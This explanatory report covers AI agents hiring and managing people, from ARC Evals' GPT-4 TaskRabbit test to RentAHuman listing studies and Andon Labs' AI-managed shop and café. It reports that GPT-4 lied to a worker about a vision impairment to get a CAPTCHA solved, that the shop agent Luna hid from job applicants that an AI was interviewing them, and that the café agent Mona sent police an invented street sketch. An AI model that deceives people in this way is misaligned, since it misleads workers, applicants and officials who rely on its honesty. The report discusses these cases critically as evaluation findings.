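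Requests to the operator cause delays in the same way. In Andon Labs' three-day trial, GPT-6.2 Astra made about four requests for human help per business. An operator who replied only in the evening could take most of the three days to answer three of them.

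## Hiring strangers online and checking their work

An agent that hires a stranger has to explain the job, choose a person and decide from a distance whether the work deserves payment. In the first well-known attempt, before GPT-4's release in March 2023, researchers used the model to get help from a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The researchers belonged to ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They wanted to know whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human control. One obstacle was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

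Vice reported that GPT-4 had deceived a real person to achieve its goal, but noted that some details were unclear. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* later supplied those details and showed that the researchers had done much of the work.

| Part of the job | GPT-4 | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | – | Told the model to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service |
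| Accounts and money | – | Supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 |
| The listing | Wrote the description, offered $20 and picked a worker | – |
| Using the website | Decided what to click and type | Did the clicking and typing, and described each page in text |
| Talking to the worker | Wrote every message | – |
| Getting unstuck | – | Replaced one step of the model's reasoning with a hint |

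The worker opened the account in about 15 minutes. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and decided to pass the puzzle to a second copy of itself, which could not have seen the images either. A researcher replaced this idea with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then asked the worker for help. The worker solved one puzzle and agreed to look at the next, but first asked jokingly whether the client was a robot.

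GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide the truth and make up an excuse, and it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The model came up with this lie itself, although it was already using a false name the researchers had given it. The worker sent the second answer, but GPT-4 left a five-star review and a tip before entering it, and by then the puzzle had expired. The researchers ended the test there, so the model never got into the account.

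This was early evidence that a language model could write a usable job advertisement, deal with the person who answered it, and lie when a lie seemed useful. It is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have hired anyone unaided, because people helped with obstacles that seemed trivial. ARC Evals allowed this help to explore abilities slightly beyond the model's reach. In the group's later paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), people stepped in only if a model refused to act. Current agents can operate a browser themselves, so they would need much less help than GPT-4 did.

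### From listing to payment on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, which opened in early February 2026, invites AI agents to hire people, whereas TaskRabbit expects its clients to be human. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani founded RentAHuman, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Workers list their location, skills and hourly rate, and an agent can search for, book and pay them, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

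Software can reach the site through two programmatic channels, an ordinary programming interface and a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the platform's guide for agents, which sets out roughly these steps:

1. The agent registers with a name and an email address and receives an access key at once. It doesn't need a human operator, though an operator can link the agent to an existing account.
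2. It posts a listing with a description, a price and between 1 and 500 places. It can also skip the listing and book one person directly.
3. Workers apply. The agent reads the applications, sends messages and accepts as many people as it has places for.
4. To book a particular person, the agent gets a link to a checkout page, where its operator pays the fee into escrow. Large business accounts pay later, once they have confirmed that the work is complete.
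5. The worker does the job and sends proof.
6. The agent approves the work, and the worker gets the money. If the agent is unhappy, it can open a dispute, which freezes the payment until an administrator decides.

An agent may still pay for a job if it does nothing at the last step. In one of the guide's examples, the job is due on 1 April and the money goes to the worker automatically on 3 April. This protects workers from clients who disappear, but it gives an agent about two days to notice bad work. One agent in Bottleneck Labs' business trial slept for more than 40 hours, which would use up most of that time.

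An agent can register without a person's help but often needs a person to make payments, though its operator can let it handle those too. According to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a client can fund escrow by card or with the stablecoin USDC and can limit wallet spending. Sazabi, which connects its own agent to RentAHuman, lets that agent fund escrow and release payments unless the operator turns those tools off.

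Other marketplaces require a person to approve spending. OpenTrain's *Developer Documentation* describes a hiring request that only creates a pending approval, which the human client must confirm before OpenTrain makes the contract and takes payment. For a first instalment of $450, the client would pay $504.95, including a 10 per cent marketplace fee and a $9.95 contract fee.

An agent can also post the same job twice by accident. API Evangelist gave RentAHuman's interface zero out of nine points for idempotency, the protection against duplicate orders. An agent that loses its connection while posting a job should therefore check for its listing before trying again.

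The jobs can be very simple. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a worker who was paid $70 to stand in central Budapest for two hours with a sign that said an AI had hired them. The client was actually an artist who wanted to try out the site. Another job paid €9 for walking in slow circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, with no reason given.

### Who posts the listings

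Two studies have tried to measure how many of RentAHuman's clients are software, and their answers look very different.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines the 303 public listings on the site on 20 February 2026. The site's server gave each listing an identifier based on how the client connected. People or programs using the website posted 204 of the listings, and the other 99 (32.7 per cent) came through programmatic channels. The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars, and 37.5 per cent of listings paid less than $10.

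YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, used a later snapshot, taken on 31 May. After he removed adverts and other posts that asked nobody to do anything, 779 listings remained, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled as having a human client, 72 (9.2 per cent) were linked to an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other".

| | February snapshot | May snapshot |
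|---|---|---|
| Listings | 303 | 779 |
| Sign of software | The connection used to post the listing | The client's label |
| Share with that sign | 32.7% | 9.2% |
| Who assigns it | The site's server | The user or the platform |
| Main weakness | A person can post through a programmatic channel | Nobody outside the site can verify the label |

Most of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human", including all 99 that had come through programmatic channels. The other three were labeled "other" or "founder". If Mehta and Deshkumar had counted labels, as YeckehZaare did, they would have found no agents.

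The market may also have changed. More than half of the February listings dated from launch week, when programmatic posting was most common, presumably partly because some developers were trying out the new service. In the following days, 24.3 per cent of listings were posted programmatically.

Neither percentage shows how many agents decided for themselves to hire someone. The busiest account on the MCP channel posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". A person filling in a form would struggle to keep up that pace, so software almost certainly did the posting. But a person could have written all 20 descriptions and told a script to send them. Conversely, the server would record an agent that operates a web browser as an ordinary website user.

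Another problem with YeckehZaare's labels is that the 72 agent listings came from only 20 displayed names, so one prolific user could noticeably shift the total. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. That seems the most likely reading of both studies, with people deciding what they want and software sometimes posting the job.

### Many profiles, few filled places

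The number of people offering to work through RentAHuman has grown quickly. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* reported about 73,000 users and a few dozen listings in the first days, then 377,000 users and more than 11,000 listings nearly a week later. By December 2026, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but the page doesn't give the number of completed jobs.

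The figure of 11,000 listings probably counted individual openings rather than separate jobs. One listing can ask for hundreds of people. On 20 February, the site's home page showed a total of 12,049, exactly the number of openings Mehta and Deshkumar found in their 303 listings. They could not confirm how the site calculated its total, but the match is hard to explain otherwise.

Of the 12,049 places, clients had filled 295. Mehta and Deshkumar's account of this is confusing. They write that 295 of 303 listings, or 97.4 per cent, were at least partly filled, yet they also give a fill rate of 0.8 per cent. The 295 must be places and not listings, because 194 of them belonged to just nine listings. The fill rate was therefore

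295 ÷ 12,049 ≈ 2.4%

Workers had sent 50,953 applications, which is about 170 for every filled place. (The paper's breakdown by channel adds up to only 29,953, which would make it about 100.)

The low rate partly reflects a few very large listings, such as those that offered $1 each to 500 people for following a social media account. More than half of the listings were also still open, so some would have filled later. The rate is higher when counting listings instead of places, as 85 of the 303 listings (28 per cent) were marked "assigned", "partially filled" or "completed".

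Even when a listing is marked "completed", it may not have earned anyone any money. Of the 37 listings with that status, 35 showed no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients were getting work out of applicants and then closing the listing without accepting or paying them. One of the two researchers had applied to follow an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application. Escrow does not protect a worker in such a case, because the client has not yet committed any money to them. However, one unpaid application is weak evidence that the practice is widespread, and some clients may have closed listings they no longer needed.

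By May, 404 of YeckehZaare's 779 listings had been cancelled. He warns against treating these as failed jobs, since the public pages show neither the work nor the payments. Still, there is little sign of a busy market. Ars Technica's reporter worked at it for two days and earned nothing. According to Y Combinator's profile of the company, *RentAHuman*, the site had 500,000 users and monthly revenue of $20,000 after two weeks, or four cents per user. The profile also mentions more substantial projects, including data collection for robotics companies. In October, Pérez Colomé concluded that the site's success was still symbolic.

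The shortage of work is bad for workers, but it gives an agent more applicants to choose from. A typical listing in February attracted 29 applications, so the residents' association could expect some choice of people to put up its posters, though it would still need one who lived near the shops. An agent can also look for workers on ordinary marketplaces, as GPT-4 did, but Amazon has closed Mechanical Turk, which had let software post small online tasks since 2005. The site's help pages now explain how workers will get their last payments.

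### Abusive listings and a simple screen

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 February listings and marked those that raised a security concern. They sorted these into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Listings |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 |
| Credential and account fraud | 8 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 |
| Acting under another person's identity | 4 |
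| Getting past login checks | 1 |

They then tested whether seven simple rules, based on keywords, numbers of places and prices, could identify abusive listings. The rules flagged 52 listings. The researchers had judged 51 of them abusive and one harmless. RentAHuman appeared to have no such screen at the time, so even a crude one would probably have helped.

The result overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the listings and then tested them on the same listings. New listings would contain wording the researchers had not seen, and a dishonest client who knew the rules could word a listing to avoid them. The totals also don't match, since the six classes contain 35 entries but the screening test counts 51 abusive listings.

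Some of the listings they marked sound fairly innocent, too. One asked a worker to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona with a cold soft drink, and several asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar worry that the same kind of request could serve a harmful plan that the worker couldn't detect.

Other job sites have the same problem. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abusive work in about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, nearly twice the share that their own rules flagged on RentAHuman. RentAHuman adds a way for software to post such jobs in bulk and to request physical work as well as online work.

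### Telling a stranger what to do

A stranger hired online knows only what the agent writes in the listing, while a regular employee also knows where supplies are kept and whom to ask. A vague listing can therefore waste the fee even if the worker is honest and careful.

Suppose the book sale's agent posts "Put up posters for our sale, $60". A worker could tape all of them to one bus shelter and still meet those terms. A better listing would require 20 posters in 20 different shop windows on two named streets by six o'clock on Friday, with each shopkeeper's permission and a photograph of each shop that shows the name above the door. The most likely problem is that too few shops agree, so the listing should also set the pay at $3 per poster. A worker who puts up only 14 would then get $42 without a dispute.

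RentAHuman's guide similarly gives a sample job that pays $200 for ten product photographs and specifies the resolution, white background and file type. In a sample dispute, the client complains that the pictures are too small and the backgrounds distracting. An administrator could settle that by opening the files, but would have had no standard to judge them by if the listing had asked for "nice photos".

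In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind turn this into a general rule, which they call contract-first decomposition. Under this rule, an agent should hand over a task only if somebody can check the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the agent should keep splitting the task until each part can be checked. For example, "promote the sale" can't be checked precisely, so the agent might split it into tasks such as "put a poster in this window."

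The rule doesn't suit every job, because some work becomes less useful when an agent splits it into checkable actions. A good salesperson at the book stall chats with visitors, notices who collects old maps and fetches the atlas from under the table. If an agent gave the salesperson a list of actions to complete instead, they might complete every one and sell fewer books.

Workers can have questions even when the instructions are clear. GPT-4 wrote in its listing that it would supply an email address for the new account, but the worker still asked whose address to use. Clearing this up took a minute because they were both in the chat. RentAHuman sends each person at most one notification email every four hours, so a worker who isn't watching the site could miss a second message for hours. An agent should put everything essential in the listing and keep checking for replies while the worker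 is working.

### What proof of completion can show

An agent that can't visit the shops has to judge whether the job is done from the proof of completion, which is whatever the worker must submit. Each kind of proof supports a narrower claim than "the job is done".

| Proof | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Something looked like this when someone took the picture | The date, the place, and everything outside the frame |
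| Video | An action took place from start to finish | What happened before and after |
| Location record | A phone was at the address | Whether its owner did any work there |
| Receipt | Somebody bought the goods | Whether the goods reached the client |
| Screenshot | A screen showed this result | Whether the result is real and will last |
| Written statement | The worker claims to have finished | Whether the claim is true |

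An agent can close some of these gaps easily. A photograph is harder to reuse if it must include a code word that the agent sends on the day. It is better to ask for two kinds of evidence that are hard to fake together, such as a shop receipt and a picture of the goods in the hall, than for two photographs. But a photograph taken on Friday can't show that the poster was still in the window on Saturday.

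An agent can sometimes infer progress from the effects of the work, without asking the worker for anything. Tomašev and colleagues call this indirect monitoring. The book sale's agent could print a different short web address on the posters for each street. If one street's address brings 40 visits to the sale's page and the other's brings none, the agent has a reason to look more closely at the second street. That wouldn't prove cheating, since the street may just be quiet.

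Proving that a job was done also burdens the worker. YeckehZaare recorded which of 13 requirements each listing contained: eleven kinds of evidence, repeated checks over time, and physical action. Written confirmation was the most common form of proof, required in 57.8 per cent of listings, followed by photographs at 37.1 per cent and proof of identity at 30.9 per cent. About a quarter required video, and about a quarter required the use of the worker's own online account. Only 48.5 per cent required physical action, although the site promises to give AI a body.

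He combined the requirements into a "proof burden" score from 0 to 5. A listing starts at a level set by its most exposing demand and gains a point for each of three conditions: more than one kind of evidence, physical action together with proof or repeated checks, and public posting or account use. A listing that required the book sale's driver to photograph the boxes would start at 2 and gain a point for physical action, totaling 3. If it also required a location record, it would start at 4 and reach the maximum of 5.

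Of the listings, 56.2 per cent scored 4 or 5. These listings had 154 different combinations of requirements, so a high score reveals little about what any one job involves. The score also measures only what clients request. YeckehZaare chose the levels himself and did not ask workers how burdensome they found them. In some listings, the requested proof was the job itself, as when a client pays for photographs.

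He found no clear difference in scores between listings labelled agent and those labelled human. At least one of physical action, proof of location or repeated checks appeared in 75.0 per cent of agent listings and 55.3 per cent of human ones. But he chose that comparison after seeing the data, and the gap shrank when he left out field research, so he treats it as an idea to test. Heavy demands didn't clearly put workers off either. Listings with higher scores had slightly fewer applications per place, but the difference disappeared once he allowed for how long each had been public.

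### How much checking is enough

An agent doesn't have to check every job to discourage cheating. Suppose it pays w for a job, and a worker who cheats saves effort worth c. The agent catches a cheat with probability p and then pays nothing. The two choices are worth

honest work: w − c

cheating: (1 − p) × w

Honest work is at least as good a deal when w − c ≥ (1 − p) × w, which simplifies to

p ≥ c/w

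If the poster job pays $60 and cheating would save $30 worth of effort, the agent has to catch at least half of the cheats. It could do this by waiting until the workers have finished, then picking half of the jobs at random and checking those thoroughly. If a check detects only 80 per cent of cheating, the agent has to check 62.5 per cent of jobs.

| Change to the poster job | Chance of being caught that deters cheating |
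|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The job pays $75 instead of $60 | 40% |
| A caught cheat also loses a $60 deposit | 25% |
| The agent wrongly rejects 10% of honest work | 60% |

Higher pay is an expensive way to keep people honest here. It adds $15 to the cost of each job, while checking 10 per cent fewer jobs at $20 a check saves an average of only $2 per job.

In theory, a deposit works much better, and Tomašev and colleagues propose one. But somebody who needs a $60 job may not have $60 to put down, or may not trust an unknown client with it. A public record of reviews has a similar effect without the upfront payment, because a worker with many good reviews could lose future jobs by doing bad work.

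The last row matters for agents that judge work badly. If an agent often fails to pay honest workers, honesty becomes less attractive, and the agent has to catch more cheats to compensate. It could avoid some of these mistakes by asking for a second photograph before rejecting work.

The formula assumes that workers care only about money and know the odds of being caught. Many people would do the job properly without any checks, and a few will cheat even when they should expect to lose money by it. A worker who discovers that the agent always accepts the first photograph will act on that, even if the listing warns of checks.

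Checking is different when the agent wants information and has nothing to compare it with. Say it needs to know whether a hall's lift works, and each person it sends gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. If it sends three people who make their mistakes independently and believes the majority, it is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

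The agent pays three times as much to go from 80 to 89.6 per cent. Five reports would bring it to 94.2 per cent.

The agent can get the same 89.6 per cent accuracy for less by asking two people first and a third only if they disagree. Two reports disagree 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the agent buys 2.32 reports on average. At $10 each, it pays an average of $23.20 instead of $30, though it has to wait longer when it needs the third report.

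The weak assumption is that the workers' answers are independent. If, in a quarter of cases, all three stay at home and read the same old web page, and that page is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 87.2 per cent of the time overall. Tomašev and colleagues mention schemes that reward whoever agrees with the majority. These can discourage random answers, but they also reward three people for repeating the same obvious guess. A video of the lift moving would probably settle the question more cheaply than a vote.

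### Matching the check to the task

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the amount of oversight should depend on the task. Two of the properties they list, verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility (how far someone can undo it), are especially useful for physical jobs. An easily checked, reversible job needs little supervision, and if it goes wrong, the agent can automatically hire someone else. If an important, irreversible job goes wrong, the agent should stop or call a person.

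A client can check a result by inspecting it directly, paying a trusted third party to do so, relying on a cryptographic proof, or comparing the answers of several participants. Cryptographic proofs suit software because they can show that a program ran correctly, but they can't confirm that a driver put the right boxes in the van.

For the book sale, the approach might look like this:

| Job | How easy is it to check? | Can the agent undo a failure? | Reasonable oversight |
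|---|---|---|---|
| Putting up posters | Easy, but in 20 places | Yes, with a second visit | Photographs, and random spot checks |
| Collecting the books | Fairly easy, if someone opens the boxes | Yes, for the price of another trip | Photographs of the contents before the driver leaves the seller |
| Choosing the most welcoming hall | Hard, because opinions differ | Only until the contract is signed | The treasurer decides from several videos |
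| Checking the hall's wiring | Hard for anyone without training | No, if someone gets hurt | A licensed electrician's certificate |
| Selling on the day | Partly, from card payments | No | Two sellers, a count of the books, and a person to call |

In the second row, one check happens earlier. A picture taken at the house-clearance firm, instead of in the hall, would have shown the mould before anyone loaded the van, and might have saved the $80 second trip. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish checks on the outcome from checks during the process, and recommend the second kind for long or critical jobs. Checking during the process helps even in this two-hour job, because the expensive mistake comes in the first ten minutes.

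Records of past work can reduce the checking needed. In the framework, an agent gives new workers small jobs with strict limits, then relaxes the limits as they build up a good history. But a worker can mislead a client by collecting easy successes before taking on something valuable. The poster worker's 50 good reviews are a reason to trust them with more posters, but little evidence that they can be left alone with the cash box.

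The framework would also protect workers. Tomašev and colleagues want contracts to compensate workers when a client cancels and to let both sides renegotiate if circumstances change. A client who rejects finished work would have to put up a deposit matching the worker's, so that a false complaint costs the client money. RentAHuman's escrow and dispute process provide some of these protections, but its guide describes no deposit for clients, and neither escrow nor the dispute process helps applicants who haven't been formally accepted.

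All this is a proposal that hasn't been tested in the field. Its authors expect thorough checking to cost more and take longer, and worry that only richer users will pay for it. They also accept that some jobs are too small for the full procedure, as many of RentAHuman's listings would be. More than a third of those listings paid under $10 in February. Sending a second person to inspect a $10 job could double its price, so an agent would often do better to accept a photograph as proof and occasionally pay for work that wasn't done properly.

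## Managing human staff in a shop and a café

Managing staff requires an agent to draw up a rota, notice who keeps coming in late, and remember rules it wrote months earlier. An agent that hires someone for a single task, such as putting up posters, doesn't need to keep track of that person after accepting photographs of the posters. Andon Labs tried AI agents as managers in 2026. An agent named Luna opened a shop in San Francisco in April, and a café managed by another agent, Mona, opened in Stockholm the same month.

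Andon Labs wanted to give its agents a harder test than its earlier trials because "running vending machines is too easy for them now", as quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. Only eight months earlier, the company had written that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

### Opening Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, a wealthy part of San Francisco, and gave a corporate card to Luna, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna had to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, SFist (2026) reported, although the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, did not expect the business to be lucrative. Luna, however, forecast a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

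Luna had instructions to work around the clock and make decisions without waiting to be asked. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* lists its tools as banking, email, bookkeeping, security cameras and the internet. Luna shares these tools with several subordinate agents. Employees write to it on Slack, and customers can speak to it on a blue telephone in the shop.

PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the agent chose what kind of shop to open, found the stock, set the prices and commissioned a muralist to paint the logo. *An AI built a boutique with $100,000, then panicked* notes that the agent had trouble keeping the logo consistent.

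Luna posted job listings, interviewed people by phone and hired two full-time workers. Luna manages them, but according to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

Some applicants did not know that an AI was interviewing them, because Luna withheld this when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. GPT-4 had lied to its TaskRabbit worker in 2023, whereas Luna left something out. But an applicant for a permanent job has more at stake than someone who solves one puzzle, and would reasonably want to know who will set their shifts.

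Luna had dealt with the lease-holder's card, the stock, the mural and the recruitment, but it forgot to schedule anyone for the opening, when the shop needed a person to unlock the door. Less than two weeks later, KTVU listed employee scheduling problems among Luna's mistakes, along with large orders of things the shop didn't need.

Candles were the best-known example, appearing in the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The shop also sold the word game Bananagrams, art prints, branded merchandise and several books about AI, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which argues that advanced AI could escape human control.

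### How the shop runs from day to day

The clearest description of Luna's work is *On Running a Real Business*, a post Andon Market published in Luna's voice 13 days after the shop opened. Responding to sceptical comments on the forum Hacker News, the post says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. That week Luna had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell artists' work on consignment, and changed employees' schedules. When a checkout tool broke, Luna reported the fault to "the Board", presumably people at Andon Labs.

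An agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, since agents often misreport what they have done. But reporters who visited describe much the same arrangement. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna handling hiring, stock, prices and suppliers while attendants greet customers and fill the shelves.

The attendants also correct their manager. Luna at first planned to have no price tags, so that customers would have to phone it about every item. Schäfer reports that the staff ignored this and labelled the goods, though Luna continued to set the prices. A human shop assistant would quickly learn that customers put things back when they can't see the price, but Luna had no experience of working in a shop and needed employees who were willing to disobey it.

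One of them, the store lead Felix, also brings in business. Local artists and traders now sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop, which also holds craft evenings. Felix introduces interested people to Luna, which negotiates the terms. This seems a sensible split, because it is easier to meet a potter in person, and agents are fairly good at settling commissions by email.

Paperwork with the city went worse. By September Luna still had no permits for the awning and the shop sign, and Felix thought a human manager would have gotten them long before.

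### The shop's finances

After about four months, roughly $62,000 of the $100,000 was left. The shop had sold 800 products for about $25,000, and Luna's use of Anthropic's models had cost about $26,000, according to Schäfer, who takes the figures from *Der Spiegel*. That makes

$25,000 ÷ 800 ≈ $31 in sales per product

$26,000 ÷ 800 ≈ $33 in AI costs per product

The shop therefore spent more on its manager's computing than it made in sales, before paying for stock, wages or rent. At $6,500 a month, Luna cost about as much as a human shop manager might earn in San Francisco.

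The real loss is probably larger than the missing $38,000. If the balance included everything, the shop would have spent $63,000 in total (100,000 + 25,000 − 62,000), of which $37,000 was for things other than AI. Andon Market lists 56 opening hours a week. Covering those hours for 17 weeks with one person on the city's minimum wage of about $19 an hour would cost about $18,000. It is hard to believe that the remaining $19,000 covered the stock, the mural, the fittings and four months' rent in Cow Hollow, so Andon Labs probably pays some of the costs separately.

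Luna's pricing did not help. It offered Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for $48, though the label gave the normal price as $25. Much of the stock comes from Amazon, even though Amazon tries to keep shopping agents off its site. A shop that buys at Amazon's retail prices has to charge more than Amazon to make a profit, and customers can compare the prices on their phones.

### The dismissal

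In August, Andon Labs reported that Luna had fired an employee for the first time. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, which sometimes kept the shop closed for hours.

Luna had noticed the lateness. For months it gave warnings and arranged extra training, but it took no action on the worker's contract, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. It had also written an attendance policy when it set up the shop, and had since lost track of it. Andon Labs says that the staff handbook "disappeared from Luna's memory", as Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports. The case then went through these steps:

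1. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
2. Luna recommended parting ways.
3. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

In Barmann's account, Luna also worked through the termination procedure and informed the worker and the other staff. Both accounts can be true if Luna sent the messages and Andon Labs, as the legal employer, ended the contract.

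Besides being late, the employee once asked to use the company card for a snack run. Luna agreed, then changed its mind, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time the employee announced a trip to the store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to look after the shop. Luna can see the shop through cameras and send messages on Slack, but it can't staff the till itself.

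Petersson thought that "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner", and that the trial had not shown an AI manager to be harsher on employees. The first claim is likely right, but the second rests on one worker, and some of Luna's apparent patience may have been forgetting. Luna's warnings show that it knew about the late arrivals, but without the handbook it had no guidance on when to move beyond warnings.

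The case is even weaker evidence that an agent would fire someone on its own initiative. Barmann felt that the people behind the project had led Luna to the decision, and the wording of their request supports this. Luna had just read the attendance policy when they asked whether a person who broke it 17 times was still a good fit, which suggested the answer they expected. Petersson also told *Inc.* that developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless" in following goals, so a later model given the same handbook might act in the first month.

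Luna then moved too quickly to replace the employee who hadn't turned up on time. It recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview. Barmann also links to an April SFist story about Luna paying female employees less. With so few staff, one person's wage could account for the difference, but an employer has to check for such patterns.

A better memory might have prevented much of this, but the shop could already have used ordinary rota software to count late arrivals and send the manager the relevant rule after the third. Anthropic improved Claudius in a similar way by making it look up costs before it quoted a price.

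### Mona's café in Stockholm

Mona, then running on Google's Gemini, did well at setting up the café, which involved dealing with Swedish offices and suppliers. It arranged the electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on the Associated Press.

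Mona's permit application to the Swedish police included an invented sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, a summary of a post by Simon Willison. The summary treats this as more serious than the café's funny mistakes, because officials and suppliers had to spend time on an experiment they hadn't joined. Limiting an agent's spending doesn't stop it from wasting other people's time.

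Mona hired more openly than Luna had. Kajetan Grzelczak, the barista, found the job on LinkedIn, where the first line of the advert said that an AI was doing the hiring. About 30 people applied, including some with doctorates. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), Mona passed over the applicants with doctorates and interviewed Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years, by voice over Zoom. The number of applicants suggests that Luna's reticence was unnecessary, though this was only one advert in another city.

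Ordering was Mona's weak point. It bought 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the ordering deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on two more purchases. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches.

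Hanna Petersson, who works for Andon Labs, blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Once an old order drops out of that window, Mona can't take it into account. This could well explain the napkins, but not the eggs, which Mona ordered in the first week, or the tinned tomatoes, which it ordered deliberately to solve a real problem. Mona made those mistakes because it lacked information about what the kitchen contained and what people put in a fresh sandwich. A stock list would fix errors like the napkins, but to fix the others, someone needs to tell the agent about the kitchen.

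The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* quotes Grzelczak saying that ordering "isn't really her strong suit". The baristas also complained that Mona sent messages at all hours, according to Pulse's *Inside the Stockholm Cafe Managed Entirely by Gemini*. An agent runs day and night, so its operator should set quiet hours for its messages.

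### From Gemini to GPT-5.5

By June, Andon Labs had moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to see how another model would run the same café. Grzelczak noticed a change in his manager. The earlier Mona was relaxed, took its time answering and didn't push. The new one checked the stock down to the individual box, and asked why the customers at one table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them any.

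On the day Nextgov/FCW visited, Mona had ordered no buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. It had booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. It had also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes.

So the closer attention to stock did not fill the counter, and the new model still had trouble with physical access. The 5 a.m. delivery resembles Luna's unstaffed opening because in both cases the agent made the arrangements but overlooked that someone had to be at the door.

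Mona listened to its staff on small matters. Grzelczak wanted a proper refrigerator for the sandwiches; Mona compared prices and bought a cheaper cold plate. When he explained that sandwiches made in advance were spoiling before anyone bought them, it agreed to stop making them ahead.

By then, a screen in the café showed that the balance had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) on 15 March to 18,486, a loss of 93.8 per cent. In May, an Associated Press report carried by PBS had put the starting budget at just over $21,000, with less than $5,000 left, and sales at more than $5,700. A later top-up might explain the difference between the two starting budgets. Daily Sabah notes that much of the early spending went on one-off set-up costs. The losses in the first weeks therefore make the café's daily trade look worse than it was.

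The café still made no profit by November, long after its set-up costs were past. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

### Who did what

Neither business ran without people, and the people were not only hands. The division of work was roughly this:

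| Work | Agent | Staff | Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Mona arranged utilities and a seating permit, and Luna commissioned the mural | – | Signed the leases |
| Hiring | Wrote the adverts, interviewed and chose | – | Formally employs the shop's workers |
| Stock | Chose and ordered it | Filled shelves, and warned about goods that would spoil or could not be cooked | – |
| Prices | Set them | Put price tags on the shop's goods against instructions | – |
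| Customers | Answered the phone and negotiated with local traders | Served people, made the coffee and introduced the traders | – |
| Faults | Reported a broken checkout | – | Looks after the café's till and technical problems |
| Dismissal | Recommended it | – | Prompted the review, checked the result and carried it out |

Luna is not the shop's owner in any ordinary sense, although the motto on its website is signed "Luna, Owner". Andon Labs bears the losses, owes the rent and makes the final decision on who keeps a job. It also chose the model and wrote the instructions, so a manager has no say in being replaced, as happened in Stockholm.

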